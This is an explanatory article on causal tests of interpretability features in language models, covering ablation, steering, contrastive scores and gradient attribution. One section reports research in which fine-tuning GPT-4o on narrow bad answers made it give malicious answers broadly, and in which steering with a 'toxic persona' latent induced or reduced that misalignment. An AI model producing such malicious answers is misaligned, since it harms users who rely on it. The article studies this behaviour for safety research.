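# Ablation and Steering as Causal Tests of Interpretability Features, and How to Read a Partly Closed Prediction Gap

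## Features, directions and what it means to mediate a prediction

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computation that produces them. Researchers studying language models often start by looking inside the network for a feature, an internal quantity that seems to represent a concept such as grammatical number or the gender of a person in the text. They then remove the feature (ablation) or add more of it (steering) while the model runs, and measure how the output changes. Papers commonly report what fraction of a prediction gap the intervention closes, where the gap is the difference between the model's predictions in two conditions.

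Understanding such a number requires knowing what a feature is and what it means for a prediction to run "through" it. The second idea comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to study, for example, how a drug produces its effect.

### Activations, logits and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation. Each entry in the vector is a neuron.

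Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, describes the stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all previous layers. The stream is a convenient place to intervene because every later layer takes it as input, so an edit at layer 10 can affect everything the model computes from layer 11 onwards.

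At the end of the stack the model converts the last activation into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a fixed function turns them into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(ℓ(a)) / Σⱼ exp(ℓ(j))

Here ℓ(a) is the logit of token a, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when we subtract one log probability from another: log p(a) − log p(b) = ℓ(a) − ℓ(b). If a model gives "is" a probability of 60 per cent and "are" 15 per cent, their logit difference is log 4, or about 1.39, however the other 25 per cent is distributed. Many experiments use this difference as their output measure.

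Single neurons make poor features, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the network represents concepts as directions in activation space, and that these directions do not line up with the individual neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a preprint survey, write this linear representation hypothesis as

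h(x) ≈ Σⱼ ρⱼ(x) wⱼ

where h(x) is the activation on input x, ρⱼ(x) is the degree to which property j is present in the input, and wⱼ is the direction for that property. A space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. With more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, and a measurement along one of them picks up traces of others. Shi and colleagues give a case small enough to check by hand: three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one concept is present at strength 1, the measurement along each of the other two directions is −½, and setting negative readings to zero removes the error. If all three are present equally, the vectors cancel and the activation is the same as if none were.

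The hypothesis is a working assumption. Mueller and colleagues point to circular representations of the days of the week and the months, which no single direction captures. In their theoretical paper *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) think the hypothesis is too restrictive to build into a general framework. Still, most ablation and steering experiments rely on it. The simplest way to get a direction is to take the average activation on inputs that have some property and subtract the average on inputs that lack it. Another is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activation, and use its weights as the direction.

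### Sparse autoencoders

Both methods need someone to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study, and it has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of values, most of them zero. Each place in that list is a latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction per latent, each scaled by that latent's value. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

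x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

with x the activation, fᵢ(x) ≥ 0 the value of latent i, vᵢ its decoder direction, b a constant vector and ε(x) the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the latents fail to rebuild. Training minimises the size of this error together with a penalty on the latents' values, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a small open model, have 64 latents for every dimension of the activation. People label a latent afterwards, by looking at the texts on which it is active or at what it causes the model to predict.

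Geiger and colleagues note that the error term never reaches zero in practice. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error terms from their account of a model's grammar, performance fell severely. So the model uses some information that no latent captures, and ablating latents will not remove it. Sparse autoencoders are also trained to reconstruct activations, without reference to the model's output, which is why Mueller and colleagues class them as correlational tools until someone intervenes on what they find.

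### Why a feature that tracks a concept may have no effect

A latent may be active on every sentence with a plural subject, and on no other, yet have nothing to do with the verb the model predicts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes this point about probes and gives two reasons. A probe for part of speech may be picking up word frequency, which correlates with it. And even where the property is present in the activation, later layers may never use it. Those layers multiply the residual stream by weight matrices. If the matrices map a direction to almost nothing, or to something irrelevant to the two tokens being compared, then moving the activation along that direction does not change the prediction.

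Information can be available even in an untrained network. Shi and colleagues review a result by Hänni and colleagues, who showed that a linear readout can recover "both A and B" for every pair of input properties from suitable one-layer networks with random weights. A successful probe for such a pair would therefore not be evidence that training had taught the network to compute it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a preprint on image models that count objects, describes mismatches between what probes can recover and what affects the model's answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count with high accuracy from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations with ones from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count there,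 so a weak probe result does not prove that a site is irrelevant.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), also a preprint, makes a more direct comparison for language models. It starts from a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and breaks the probe's direction down into sparse autoencoder latents. It then ranks the latents in two ways, by their alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's own answer is to them. The two rankings overlap by only about 12 per cent. Ablating latents that rank high on both flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 6 per cent for sets of the same size that ranked high only for the probe and 1 per cent for random sets. In this experiment, which covers one model and one concept, tracking alone was a poor guide to effect, though the probe-only latents did have more effect than random ones.

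### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the field to the method that most later work builds on. It illustrates the method with a drug that acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Aspirin is therefore a mediator, because part of the drug's effect on the disease passes through it. In a language model, the text corresponds to the drug, the prediction to the disease outcome, and a neuron or group of neurons to the aspirin. An experimenter can run the same sentence through the model with and without the treatment, which is not possible with a patient.

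Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1 per cent and "she" about 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. When "nurse" was changed to "man", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 13.1. Changing one word therefore multiplied the ratio of "he" to "she" more than ninetyfold. To find out how much of this effect passed through particular neurons, Vig and colleagues added two mixed runs. One used the nurse sentence with the chosen neurons set to their values from the man sentence, and the other used the man sentence with those neurons set to their values from the nurse sentence.

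Write c₀ for the original input and c₁ for the changed one, Z₀ and Z₁ for the mediator's natural values on each, and Y(c, z) for the output measure when the model runs on input c with the mediator set to z. Then:

- Total effect = Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀). Everything changes.
- Direct effect = Y(c₁, Z₀) − Y(c₀, Z₀). The input changes and the mediator stays as it was.
- Indirect effect = Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀). The input stays as it was and only the mediator changes.

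Vig and colleagues divided each difference by the baseline Y(c₀, Z₀) because the raw ratios varied so much from sentence to sentence. The example below uses plain differences in the logarithm of the "he" to "she" ratio, which are easier to follow. The values for the runs without intervention come from the nurse and man probabilities above, and the values for the mixed runs are invented.

| Input | Neurons at "nurse" values | Neurons at "man" values |
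|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| The man said that | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The total effect is 2.6 − (−2.0) = 4.6. The indirect effect is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, and the direct effect is 1.2 − (−2.0) = 3.2. Because these two add up to the total, we can say that a little under a third of the effect passes through these neurons.

The direct and indirect effects do not have to add up to the total effect. The indirect effect can also be measured by starting with the man sentence and putting the neurons back to their nurse values, which gives Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀). Geiger and colleagues define it this way. In the table both versions give 1.4, but if the bottom-left entry were 0.5, the first version would still be 1.4, the second would be 2.1, and the direct effect would be 2.5. The direct effect and the second version always sum to the total, because Y(c₁, Z₀) cancels. The direct effect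 and the first version do so only when the two versions agree, and in a non-linear network they need not agree. For the attention heads of GPT-2 (the components that move information between token positions), Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the direct and indirect effects approximately summed to the total.

They also found that the effect was concentrated in a small part of the network. On 2,873 sentences about professions, setting about 4 per cent of the neurons in the small version of GPT-2 was enough to match the effect of setting all of them. On a separate set of sentences about pronouns, 10 of the 144 attention heads matched the effect of all 144. They selected these components by their measured indirect effects, which takes a lot of compute because each candidate requires its own run of the model.

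### The prediction gap

The total effect in the nurse example is a prediction gap, which is the difference in a chosen output measure between two conditions or two models. An experimenter averages the measure over many inputs in each condition, then subtracts one average from the other.

In their October preprint *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) ask models questions about films, songs, cities and basketball players, some known to the model and some not. They measure how often the model declines to give a substantive answer, and define the gap as the rate for unknown names minus the rate for known ones. They test a feature only where the confidence interval for this gap excludes zero, since otherwise there is nothing to explain.

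A gap can also be between a model's predictions before and after training. Vig and colleagues ran their sentences about professions through a GPT-2 small with random weights and got an average total effect of 0.12, compared with 112.28 for the trained model. Practically all of the sensitivity to gender comes from training, and one may ask which features mediate it. This is harder to test than mediation between two inputs to the same model, where a value from one run can be copied to the same neuron or latent in the other. A neuron in a network with random weights has no particular relation to the neuron with the same index in the trained network, so copying values between them would mean little. Copying is more reasonable between a model and a further-trained version of it, where much of the internal organisation may survive, but whether it does needs to be checked.

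In either setting the fraction closed is the change an intervention causes, divided by the gap.

### Four claims about a feature

"The model represents gender along this direction" can mean several things, and Che and Li separate four of them. Each needs its own test.

| Claim | What it asserts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature takes different values when the behaviour is present and when it is absent | Check the separation on inputs that played no part in choosing the feature |
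| Control | Changing the feature's value changes the behaviour | Steer, and record the value the feature actually reaches |
| Sufficiency | The value the feature naturally takes alongside the behaviour is enough to produce it | Installation: copy that value into a matched input that lacks the behaviour |
| Dependence | The model's own computation of the behaviour relies on the feature | Removal: copy in the value from the input that lacks the behaviour. Rescue: disturb the model at an earlier point, restore the feature, and see how much of the behaviour returns |

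Che and Li call the last claim "use". Installation and removal are the two versions of the indirect effect from the nurse example, one starting from each of the two matched inputs. Ablation resembles removal, but it replaces the feature's value with zero, an average or some other reference value, which may not be a value the feature would take on the matched input. Geiger and colleagues observe that ablation addresses whether a model uses a concept, but not how.

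Steering can show that a feature controls the model's output, but not that the model depends on it. The experimenter chooses how strongly to steer, and strong steering can push a feature well beyond its natural range, where the model's response may not resemble anything it does on ordinary text. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the presence of information to an account that predicts new interventions, and they place ablation and steering together on the fifth. Separating them is more useful for judging a partly closed gap, because the two tests can support different conclusions about the same feature.

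Tests of sufficiency and dependence can also give different results. If two components carry the same information, removing one may leave the behaviour intact, even though restoring it after a disturbance brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour needs both components, removing either destroys it, and restoring only one does not help. Che and Li therefore accept either removal or rescue as evidence of dependence and take the larger of the two results as its strength.

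## How a contrastive score picks features, and why it does not predict their effect

Testing every latent in a large autoencoder by intervention takes at least one model run for each latent on each input. Researchers therefore usually shortlist latents with a contrastive score, which ranks them by how differently they activate on two sets of inputs. The score uses only recorded activations, so it measures association rather than causal effect.

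### From two sets of inputs to a shortlist

Suppose we want latents related to a model's refusals. We collect a set A of prompts that the model refuses and a set B of similar prompts that it answers, and run the model on both. At a chosen layer, the encoder turns every activation into latent values. For each latent we average the values over the token positions in a prompt and then over the prompts in each set, and subtract:

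sᵢ = (1/|A|) Σ f̄ᵢ(x) over x in A − (1/|B|) Σ f̄ᵢ(x) over x in B

Here f̄ᵢ(x) is the average value of latent i on prompt x, and |A| and |B| are the numbers of prompts in A and B. We sort the latents by sᵢ and keep the top k, perhaps 10 or 100. Sorting by absolute value instead also selects latents that are more active on the answered prompts.

Several other scores use the same recordings:

- The firing-rate difference compares how often a latent is active in each set, whatever its value.
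- A rank test, such as the Mann–Whitney test, is based on how often a random prompt from A has a higher value than a random prompt from B.
- Correlation also works when the behaviour is a matter of degree, such as the log probability of an answer.
- A probe coefficient is the slope of the line that best predicts the behaviour from the latent's value, or from the activation's component along the latent's decoder direction.

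The choice of score matters, as three invented latents show. In the rank-test column, ties count as half.

| Latent | Values in A | Values in B | Mean difference | Firing-rate difference | Chance that A exceeds B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always 10 | always 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 on half the prompts, else 0 | always 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 300 on one prompt in 100, else 0 | always 0 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.07 |

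The mean difference ranks latent 3 first, the firing-rate difference ranks latent 2 first, and the correlation and probe coefficient both rank latent 1 first. The mean difference, correlation and probe coefficient are still closely related. When the two sets are the same size, the covariance between a latent and the label "A or B" is a quarter of the mean difference. Dividing that covariance by the latent's variance gives the probe coefficient, and dividing it by the product of the latent's and the label's standard deviations gives the correlation. The probe coefficient therefore tends to favour latents that vary little, while the mean difference favours latents with large values.

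### Persona features: a difference score followed by a steering filter

The two sets can also come from two models reading the same prompts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used such a score to look for the latents behind a side effect of fine-tuning. After they trained GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, the model also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

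Their autoencoder had 2.1 million latents at the model's middle layer. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 44 prompts that can elicit malicious answers, averaged each latent's activation over all tokens except the system message, and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. To get one stable ranking, they averaged these differences over nine fine-tuned models. They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases.

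Next, they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. They then tried a range of strengths for each of the 40, chose the highest that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent, and measured misalignment again, which left ten latents. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction with these ten made them less misaligned.

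Wang and colleagues number each latent by its place in the original ranking. The ten with the strongest effects are numbers 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. Number 10, which they call the "toxic persona" latent because it is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect. None of the nine latents with larger increases made the final list, so taking the top ten by difference would have found only one of these ten.

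The difference score was still useful because it cut the candidates from 2.1 million to few enough for the team to test. It may also have excluded good candidates. The team did not steer with any latent outside the top 1,000, so we do not know how many of those would have done as well.

### Why activation data leave the effect open

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) argue in a preprint, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, that in general neither a better score nor more data would make the steering step unnecessary.

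In one of their examples, an activation has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, which are equal on every input, and the output is x₂. Suppose three inputs give the activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), with outputs 1, 2 and 3. Steering x₁ alone has no effect on the output. For instance, raising x₁ by 1 turns (2, 2) into (3, 2), and the output stays at 2. Yet a probe on x₁ fits the data perfectly with a slope of 1, which suggests that raising x₁ by 1 would raise the output by 1.

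More inputs of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Because the two coordinates never differ, x₁, the average of x₁ and x₂, and 3x₁ − 2x₂ all give the same output on each input. Steering x₁ by 1 would change these outputs by 1, ½ and 3. More generally, a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ fits the data for any number a, and steering x₁ by 1 changes it by a, so the recorded activations and outputs are compatible with any effect, including a negative one.

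Guo and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the average edit has a component outside the span of the differences between observed activations, meaning all linear combinations of those differences. Then we can add a linear term to the output function that is zero at every observed activation and has any slope we choose along the edit. The effect of the edit can therefore take any value, while every score computed from the observed data stays the same, including mean differences, correlations, rank tests and probe coefficients.

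In the experiments, steering edits almost always left the span. For the typical latent, more than 99.9 per cent of the edit's length lay outside it. But each group had at most eleven prompts, which can span no more than ten dimensions, and the models' activations have between 768 and 4,096. Thousands of varied prompts might span the whole space, and the proof would then no longer apply in this strict form. The practical difficulty would remain wherever two directions nearly always vary together, because very few inputs would separate them.

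The result also applies only to methods that use activation data alone. A researcher with the model's weights can find out how the output responds to an edit by making the edit or computing a gradient.

### Gradient attribution

The gradient of the output with respect to an activation lists, for each entry of the activation, how fast the output changes as that entry increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes it. Multiplying the gradient by an edit, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a prediction of the edit's effect:

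- Steering by c units along direction v: predicted change = c × (v · ∇Y)
- Setting latent i to zero at one position: predicted change = −fᵢ × (vᵢ · ∇Y)

where ∇Y is the gradient of the output measure Y and the dot stands for the sum of products. If a latent has the value 4, and moving the activation along its decoder direction raises the log probability of the answer at a rate of 0.05 per unit, then the predicted effect of removing the latent is −0.2. For an ablation at several positions, we add up the predictions.

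One forward and one backward pass per input give the gradient at every position, and multiplication then gives a prediction for every latent. This takes far less compute than a separate run for each latent. Guo and colleagues average the prediction over inputs and call the result the intervention attribution. In the example with equal coordinates, the gradient for x₁ is 0, so the attribution is correctly 0, whereas the probe is wrong.

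Gradients are also limited, because they describe only very small edits exactly. The table below shows three small cases from the preprint, with an added column for the average change the edit actually causes.

| Activation | Output | Edit | Probe prediction | Gradient prediction | Real average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| x₁ = x₂ always | x₂ | add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
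| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | set to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ |

Each row shows a different source of disagreement between the probe and the gradient. In the top row, the output curves, so the slope between the two observed points differs from the slope at each point. In the middle row, the probe attributes to x₁ the effect of a coordinate that moves with it. In the bottom row, the model is more sensitive where the edit is larger. This can happen in any ablation, because removing a latent makes a larger edit where the latent is more active. Guo and colleagues prove that these three sources account for the whole disagreement. But in the bottom row the probe matches the real change and the gradient predicts twice as much, so whether gradients predict better in practice is an empirical question.

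### Probes and gradients compared in four models

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a public sparse autoencoder at one layer. The eleven tasks included recalling capitals and birthplaces, giving antonyms, continuing a pattern and doing two-digit arithmetic. They measured output as the log probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations for that task. They chose candidate latents on 7,063 prompts with FDFI, a statistical measure of importance that allows for correlation between latents, and measured effects on 1,755 other prompts.

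Each probe was fitted within groups of prompts with the same task, answer and length in tokens. When the groups were pooled instead, differences between them accounted for a median of 63 to 82 per cent of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. A pooled probe would have reflected mostly which answer was correct and how long the prompt was. Any contrastive score has this problem if its two sets differ in more than the behaviour under study.

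For steering, the median attribution was only 2.8 to 4.6 per cent as large as the probe coefficient, so the probe typically overstated the effect of a small edit more than twentyfold. Coefficients estimated from small groups are noisy, and noise alone would produce some gap. But in simulations where noise was the only source of disagreement, the median ratio was 7 to 23 per cent, well above the observed ratio. The evidence about individual latents is weaker, with a statistically significant gap in 227 of the 756 combinations of latent and task.

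The attributions matched the results of small steering edits almost perfectly. This is expected, because a gradient describes the effect of very small edits, and these edits typically changed the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of one per cent. Larger edits are more informative. When the edit was as large as the latent's highest observed value, the attribution still had the right sign for about 95 to 98 per cent of the FDFI-selected combinations. At five times that size, the attribution was off by more than half for most of them.

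The difference between the gradient and probe predictions was most striking under ablation. The researchers set one latent at a time to zero at every position except the first. Among the cases where the output changed at all, the gradient predictions had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent and the probe predictions in 17 to 35 per cent.

The probe got only 17 per cent of the signs right, whereas random guessing would get about half. Much of the low score comes from using only the activation at the final position of the prompt, where many latents are never active. For those latents the probe predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. They also tried probes on values averaged over all positions, which removed nearly all the zeros. These probes were still unreliable. They disagreed in sign with the attribution for 16 to 54 per cent of latents, and their predictions were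 typically 3 to 18 times as large.

For example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that FDFI ranks first for this task changes the probability to 0.353, while removing the one ranked 23rd changes it to 0.403, even though that edit is only a quarter of the size. Estimates from the gradient were close to both results. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates them but doesn't add evidence.

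They also tested which score finds the latents with the largest effects. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, they selected up to ten latents with each score and removed them together on prompts not used in the selection. The table gives the average advantage of the latents chosen by attribution, in standard deviations of the answer's log probability.

| Score compared with attribution | Average advantage of attribution | Combinations where attribution had the larger effect |
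|---|---|---|
| Probe coefficient | 1.06 | 28 of 28 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 28 of 28 |
| Mean difference | 0.72 | 24 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.49 | 23 of 28 |

The plain mean difference did better than the other three simple scores, probably because it favours latents with large values, and removing those makes a large edit. Its disadvantage against attribution is also less certain, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for five comparisons. The difference from FDFI is not significant even without the correction. The researchers designed this comparison after seeing their main results, which is another reason to wait for a replication.

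### Latents that respond to text and latents that change it

If activity and effect were merely hard to compare, a latent that is active on a concept might still usually promote it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the two properties seldom go together. They began by listing the 20 tokens that each latent seems to promote. To do this they multiplied its decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's last activation into logits, a technique known as the logit lens. They then defined two scores:

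- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on its list.
- The output score starts from a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". The researchers amplify the latent and find the highest-ranking token on the list. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute (1 − r/V) × p, and subtract the value without amplification.

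They computed input and output scores for 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and in between both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both.

For example, a latent in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is near zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 whose list contains only forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Someone who chose latents by the words that activate them would have missed the layer 22 latent.

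Arad and colleagues then used the output score as a filter. Keeping only the latents that scored at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a steered text from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number of latents at random made no difference. This test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success both count tokens from the same list.

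Arad and colleagues' results on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, are more independent. A language model judges whether the text contains the concept, reads well and follows the instruction. On two layers of Gemma-2-9B, filtered latents scored 0.546 and 0.470, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the benchmark's own report. The paper bases its claim of a two- to threefold improvement on this comparison. But their own run without a filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, and relative to that run, the filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. The benchmark also pairs each concept with a latent, so discarding a latent discards its concept, and the remaining concepts may be easier.

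The input score is not contrastive, and a latent could score low on it even if its activation differs greatly between two sets of prompts. The paper still gives a reason to doubt that contrastive scores predict a latent's effect. These scores pick out latents that respond to what distinguishes the inputs, and such latents may do little to promote the matching words, especially in the early layers.

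Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested whether a direction computed as the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of examples steers well when the two sets of activations are far apart. They tested 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, and talking like a pirate or like Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they took 200 examples, computed a direction at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-4.1 rate how strongly the steered answers showed the behaviour.

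The correlation between separation and steering success was −0.045, with a p-value of 0.756. With 50 behaviours, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong positive relationship but not a modest one. The paper also uses "separation" for two different quantities, the distance between activations in one passage and a difference in trait scores in another. And the correlation compares 50 behaviours, each with its own direction, whereas a contrastive score ranks the latents for one behaviour. Bas and Novak do report that separation shrank as they added examples, yet steering improved, which is another reason to distrust large separations. Averages over fewer examples contain more noise, and noise pushes two averages apart.

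### Why selection and testing need separate data

Noise matters even more when a researcher picks the top latent from a long list. Suppose no latent is related to the behaviour, and the measured differences are independent, normally distributed noise. A common autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 latents, and the largest of that many differences will on average be about 4 standard errors above zero. With 2.1 million latents, it will be about 5. The top latent would look strongly related to the behaviour on the prompts used for the ranking, but its expected difference on new prompts would be zero.

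Choosing latents by their measured effect creates the same bias, and the bias carries over to the published result if the number used to choose a latent is also reported as its effect. Wang and colleagues ranked latents and steered with them on the same 44 prompts, so the misalignment scores of their ten latents are probably somewhat too high. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the same latents also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, and steering with them produced misaligned behaviour on a broader set of prompts.

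The remedy is to divide the prompts into a selection set and a test set before looking at any results. Guo and colleagues drew 80 per cent of their prompts at random for selection, and dropped ten of the rest because they also occurred in the selection set. The two sets still share many sentence templates and countries, so a latent tied to one phrasing could pass the test. To make claims about new phrasings, a researcher should hold out whole templates.

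The cleanest design uses one set of prompts to rank the latents, another to filter them by steering and set the dose, and a third to measure the effect. Separate data remove the exaggeration that comes from selecting the best results, but they do not make an association causal. In the example with two equal coordinates, the probe's slope is also 1 on every new input, and steering x₁ still does nothing.

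## What ablating the selected features does to the output

A contrastive score gives a shortlist of latents but doesn't show whether the model's output depends on them. Ablation tests this by comparing the output with and without the latents' contribution. The size of the difference depends on what the edit removes, what it substitutes, and which other latents are used for comparison.

### Removing a latent, a set of latents or a direction

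In the sparse autoencoder's equation, x = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) vⱼ + b + ε(x), latent i contributes fᵢ(x) vᵢ to the activation. To remove the latent, we subtract that contribution,

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) vᵢ

and the later layers run on x′ instead of x. The other latents' contributions, the constant and the error all stay in place.

Another way to ablate the latent is to set it to zero and pass the decoder's output to the next layer. But that output is x − fᵢ(x) vᵢ − ε(x), so this also removes everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Suppose a logit difference is 3.0 in the normal run, 2.2 when the model runs on the full reconstruction, and 2.0 when it runs on the reconstruction without latent i. Comparing 2.0 with 3.0 gives the latent an effect of 1.0, but 0.8 of that comes from the missing error. The latent's effect should be measured against 2.2, which gives 0.2.

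Marks and colleagues found that a model's grammar can depend heavily on the error terms. The Alignment Forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes a similar experiment on Gemma-2-2B, in which restoring a narrow group of latents in later layers completely undid the damage from removing the error terms. Later layers seem to compute some of their latents from information that the earlier autoencoders miss.

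For a set S of latents, we subtract all their contributions at once:

x′ = x − Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ over i in S

The effect of ablating several features together need not equal the sum of their separate effects, because the later layers are not linear. Ablating a small set can destroy a behaviour. Marks and colleagues eliminated subject-verb agreement by ablating only a few latents, with every error term left in place. The same result required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

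A direction from a probe, or from a difference between averages, has no encoder to supply its value. We use the activation's own component along it instead. If u is a direction of length 1, the edit is

x′ = x − (u · x) u

To remove several directions, we replace them with perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space and then subtract the component along each. Otherwise the edit would subtract any part the original directions share more than once.

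Removing a latent's contribution is different from removing everything along its decoder direction. Suppose two latents have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and values 2 and 5, and the constant and the error are zero. The activation is then (2, 0) + (3, 4) = (5, 4). Subtracting the first latent's contribution leaves (3, 4), which still has a component of 3 along (1, 0) because the two directions overlap. Subtracting the whole component along (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), so it also removes part of the second latent's contribution. The first edit tests whether the model depends on that latent's contribution, while the second tests whether it depends on anything along that direction.

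### What to put in the feature's place

Subtracting a contribution sets the feature to zero. To set a latent to some other value r, we compute x′ = x + (r − fᵢ(x)) vᵢ, and for a direction x′ = x + (r − u · x) u. Researchers use several reference values:

- Zero ablation sets r to 0 on every input.
- Mean ablation uses the feature's average over a reference set of inputs. Marks and colleagues compute a separate average for each token position.
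- Resample ablation uses the feature's value on another input, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its value on a matched input that lacks the relevant information, such as the same sentence with different names.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions, which the experimenter finds by gradient descent.

Zero is a natural ablation value for a latent, since most latents are zero on most tokens. It is harder to justify for other components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a preprint, argues that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. For example, if the component along a direction were about 40 on every input, setting it to zero would produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes.

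An invented example shows how far the methods can disagree. A latent's value f is 4 on half the inputs and 6 on the other half. The table gives two outputs that later layers might compute from f.

| Output | Normal run | Latent set to 0 | Latent set to its mean, 5 | Latent resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 4 or 6 | 0 | 5 | 4 or 6, whatever the input |
| (f − 5)² | 1 | 25 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, all three edits erase the information about which kind of input the model received, but only zero ablation changes the average output. A researcher who reports only the average change would conclude from mean ablation and resampling that the latent does nothing. In the bottom row, the output is 1 for both values the latent takes. Zero ablation still raises the output by 24 and mean ablation lowers it by 1, because both set the latent to a value it never takes. Resampling correctly shows no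 effect.

The effect of mean ablation also depends on which text the mean covers. Suppose a latent is active on one in a thousand tokens of ordinary text, with a value of 20. Its mean over that text is 0.02, so mean ablation is almost the same as zero ablation. But if the mean covers only prompts that show the behaviour, where the latent is always close to 20, mean ablation sets it to about 20 and barely changes it.

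Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared the methods on a task in which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They ablated the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time and measured the loss, or how far the predictions moved from those of the intact model. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11 per cent of that from zero ablation, 18 per cent of that from resampling and 33 per cent of that from mean ablation. Zero ablation therefore made a typical component look about nine times as important as optimal ablation did.

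Li and Janson explain the difference by distinguishing two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value, which may match a different input or contradict what other components carry, so that later layers receive a combination that did not occur in training. The replacement values in zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation don't depend on the current input, so all four methods delete everything the component carried about it. Any difference in loss between them must therefore come from spoofing.

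Optimal ablation has the smallest loss of the four because it uses the constant replacement value that minimizes expected loss. Random replacement values cannot do better, since their expected loss is an average of the losses from constant values. Some spoofing may remain, because every possible value could carry some misleading information.

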